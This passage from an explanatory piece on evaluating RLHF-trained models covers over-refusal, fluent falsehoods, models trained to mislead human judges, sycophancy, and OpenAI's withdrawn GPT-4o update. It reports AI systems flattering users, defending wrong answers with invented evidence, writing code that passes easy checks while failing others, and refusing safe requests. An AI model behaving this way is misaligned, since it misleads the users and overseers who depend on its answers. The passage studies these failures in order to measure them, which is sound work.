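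Chehbouni and colleagues trace the pattern to the data. "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the red-teaming prompts, while "old" and "young" appear more often in ordinary requests for help. Removing the records with identity terms, about 4 percent of the data, reduced GPT-2's refusals of safe prompts for nearly every term. This is fairly good evidence that the model had learned to treat the names of some groups as signs of a harmful request. However, it also refused fewer unsafe prompts, so the filter didn't simply make the model better at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones.

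### Falsehoods that people don't notice

Crowdworkers often preferred replies with dead links, even though a reader can check a link by clicking it. Bai and colleagues call these links probably one of the simplest lies to debunk.

The reward model made a related mistake when it preferred a fluent but wrong account of US presidential elections. In each of its three most confident errors on that test, it preferred a thorough but subtly wrong reply to an honest admission of ignorance. A policy could exploit this preference, but we can't tell from three errors on human-written replies how often it would happen with a policy's own replies.

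Training on the HH data did, however, improve Anthropic's larger models on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and the improvement grew with model size. Bai and colleagues still doubted that human feedback was the best way to make models honest, since many sources of truth don't depend on human judgment.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether preference training makes errors harder to spot. They used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People judged whether the models' answers from before and after training were correct. The question task was run with two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar answers and the other on public votes in Chatbot Arena.

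| | Questions, specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the share of answers people approved | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Judgments that were wrong | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that people accepted | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | up 18.3 points |

Training barely made the answers more accurate. People approved more of them because the models had become better at defending wrong answers, for example by selecting evidence from the passage or inventing it. The trained models also wrote programs that were harder to read and that more often passed the simple tests people wrote while failing other tests.

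The programming result is less surprising than the other two, because the model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests, which were much like the checks people ran. In the question task, people had only three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens, which most would need 15 minutes to read. They would surely have caught more errors with more time. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, since they earned twice as much for a correct judgment. None of these models was trained on the HH data, so the size of the effect in models trained on it is unknown.

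### Agreement with the user

*Sycophancy* is agreeing with people or flattering them when they need a correction. A judge who shares the user's mistake may count sycophancy as helpfulness.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for it in 15,000 pairs from the helpful part of the HH data. GPT-4 compared the two replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. The researchers then fitted this model to the crowdworkers' choices:

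$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if reply A has more of feature $i$, −1 if reply B does, and 0 if they are equal, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight of that feature. The model predicted 71.3 percent of held-out choices, about as many as Anthropic's largest reward model did.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but its effect was modest. No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 points. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to win. A feature that raises the probability from 50 to 56 percent has a weight of 0.24. If truthfulness and agreement both had that weight, a truthful reply that corrected the user and a false reply that agreed with them would be equally likely to win, other things being equal.

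Sharma and colleagues' features didn't separate deserved agreement from flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) made that distinction in 18,060 HH comparisons where the user had made a claim. It used a language model to judge whether the claim was valid and how far each reply agreed with it. The preferred reply was more agreeable in 35.5 percent of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9 percent. When the two replies differed in how much they agreed with the user, the more agreeable one won 59 percent of the time, about the same advantage that longer replies have in the HH data.

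| The user's claim | Gap in favour of agreement |
|---|---|
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | 15.1 points |
| Valid, about facts | 14.5 points |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | 14.7 points |
| Contested, about facts | 9.8 points |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | 3.4 points |

Crowdworkers mostly rewarded agreement where it was reasonable. The gap also fell from 12.5 points for low-stakes claims to 2.9 for high-stakes ones. This weakens the popular explanation that models learn to flatter people from human feedback. The risk remains because, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest, a model may learn a general link between agreement and reward from cases where agreement was right, then apply it where it isn't.

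Optimising against a reward model can reduce or increase sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues studied the reward model behind Claude 2, which was trained partly on the HH data. When they used it to choose the best of up to 32 replies, the chosen replies were less likely to give wrong answers that matched the user's beliefs or to repeat the user's mistakes. During reinforcement learning, however, the policy repeated the user's mistakes more often, and its feedback on arguments increasingly matched the user's opinion of them.

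They also tested this reward model on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. This was partly because it favored detail, since corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than the agreeable reply. For the hardest misconceptions, however, the agreeable reply still beat these detailed corrections 45 percent of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The test was deliberately severe, because each agreeable reply was the best of 4,096 attempts.

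Users can't be relied on to notice sycophancy either. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites research in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased.

An HH win rate also can't detect sycophancy caused by user profiles, because HH prompts don't contain them. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points.

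### OpenAI's withdrawn update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, it said the changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

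Before the release, some testers found the model slightly "off". But users responded well in A/B tests, which show different versions to different people, and according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!* OpenAI went ahead because of those results. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reports that the company had no test for excessive agreeableness.

The user ratings were not the only cause, since several changes to training happened at once and ChatGPT's memory feature made the problem worse. Still, the case closely resembles a misleading win rate, because real users favoured a model in comparisons even though it was worse for some of them. A direct test for sycophancy would have had a good chance of catching the problem.

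### Whether a stated preference is a preference at all

All of this assumes that people's choices express real, if sometimes mistaken, preferences. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) dispute that assumption, citing decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or made up a preference on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind.

They looked for the same behaviour in PRISM and PluriHarms, two data sets where people gave scores on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, one person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, one person scored two requests for help disabling a reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0 for harmfulness, although the requests had essentially the same meaning. For prompts with the same meaning but different wording, 29 percent of paired scores differed by more than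 15 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 cases in which someone had given clearly different scores to the same exchange. They judged that the person had no real opinion in 57 percent of these cases and had formed one on the spot in another 32 percent. These percentages cover only the inconsistent cases, so they don't mean that most ratings lack a real opinion behind them.

The errors were also biased in one direction, which is more worrying for safety data. Less consistent annotators rated content as 13 points less harmful on average, a bias that random noise would not produce. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts, though removing any group would reverse some close verdicts. The filter may also partly select strict annotators over thoughtful ones, because someone who scores nearly everything at 100 will look perfectly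 consistent.

It isn't clear how far this applies to the HH data. Choosing between two replies is easier than placing one on a 100-point scale, and a person whose scores drift from day to day might still choose the same reply every time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons between replies of clearly different quality probably reflect stable preferences. The HH files don't include repeated judgments by the same person, so nobody can run their test on them.

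Anthropic left "helpful" largely undefined, so workers can each be consistent and still judge by different standards. One may take the word to mean informative and another comforting, and the average of their choices then doesn't correspond to either meaning.

The best argument for using preferences is that no other measure gets as close to what users want. Bai and colleagues argue that human feedback is most valuable when people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalise. For example, most people can pick the kinder of two replies to a grieving friend, even though nobody can write a formula for a kind reply. Factual tests and task scores also depend on someone's judgement of what matters, usually a researcher's, so discarding preferences would replace the user's judgement with that person's.

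That defence is persuasive for relevance, clarity and tone, which a person can judge by reading. It is much weaker for the consequences of using a reply. A crowdworker who asks for a recipe picks a reply before cooking anything, so the choice records which recipe looked better. Preferences are therefore a poor substitute for checking whether a reply was true, safe or useful in practice.

### What to report beside the win rate

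Each of these problems needs a measure that scores the policy's reply on its own, without an opponent.

1. **Harmless rate.** Two readers mark the policy's replies to red-teaming prompts as acceptable, unhelpful or harmful, and grade the harmful ones by severity. They do the same for the starting policy and the held-out replies, without knowing which is which. Rare harm needs a large sample. If readers find no serious harm in $n$ independent replies, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, so 300 clean replies only rule out rates above 1 percent. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000.
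2. **Refusals on safe and unsafe prompts.** Both figures are necessary, since a policy that refuses everything gets a perfect score on the unsafe prompts. A reader or a language model should separate refusals from claims of confusion, which phrase matching can't do reliably.
3. **Factual errors.** Readers with enough time and internet access check about 200 replies that contain factual claims, and open every link. The report should give separate shares for correct answers, wrong answers and admissions of ignorance. Otherwise a policy could reduce its errors simply by answering less.
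4. **Sycophancy.** The team asks questions with known answers, then asks them again with a wrong suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is Sydney, but I'm really not sure." The fall in accuracy measures the effect. In Sharma and colleagues' tests it reached 27 percent for a Llama 2 model. A second test challenges correct answers. When a user asked "Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 percent of questions.
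5. **Task success.** Some requests have a result that someone can check, such as a letter that must contain five facts or instructions that another person then follows. For advice, the team can ask people again after they have tried it.
6. **Results by group.** The team puts different groups into the same prompts and reports the refusal and error rates for each, along with the largest gap. It needs many different prompts, because sampling 25 replies to one prompt reveals little about the next.

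The team should set limits on these measures before it sees the win rate. At a sensible minimum, a policy should not count as an improvement if it does more serious harm than the starting policy. In the 1,000-prompt example, the new policy gave ten dangerous replies against one, a difference too large to attribute to chance, so it would fail despite its eight-point lead.
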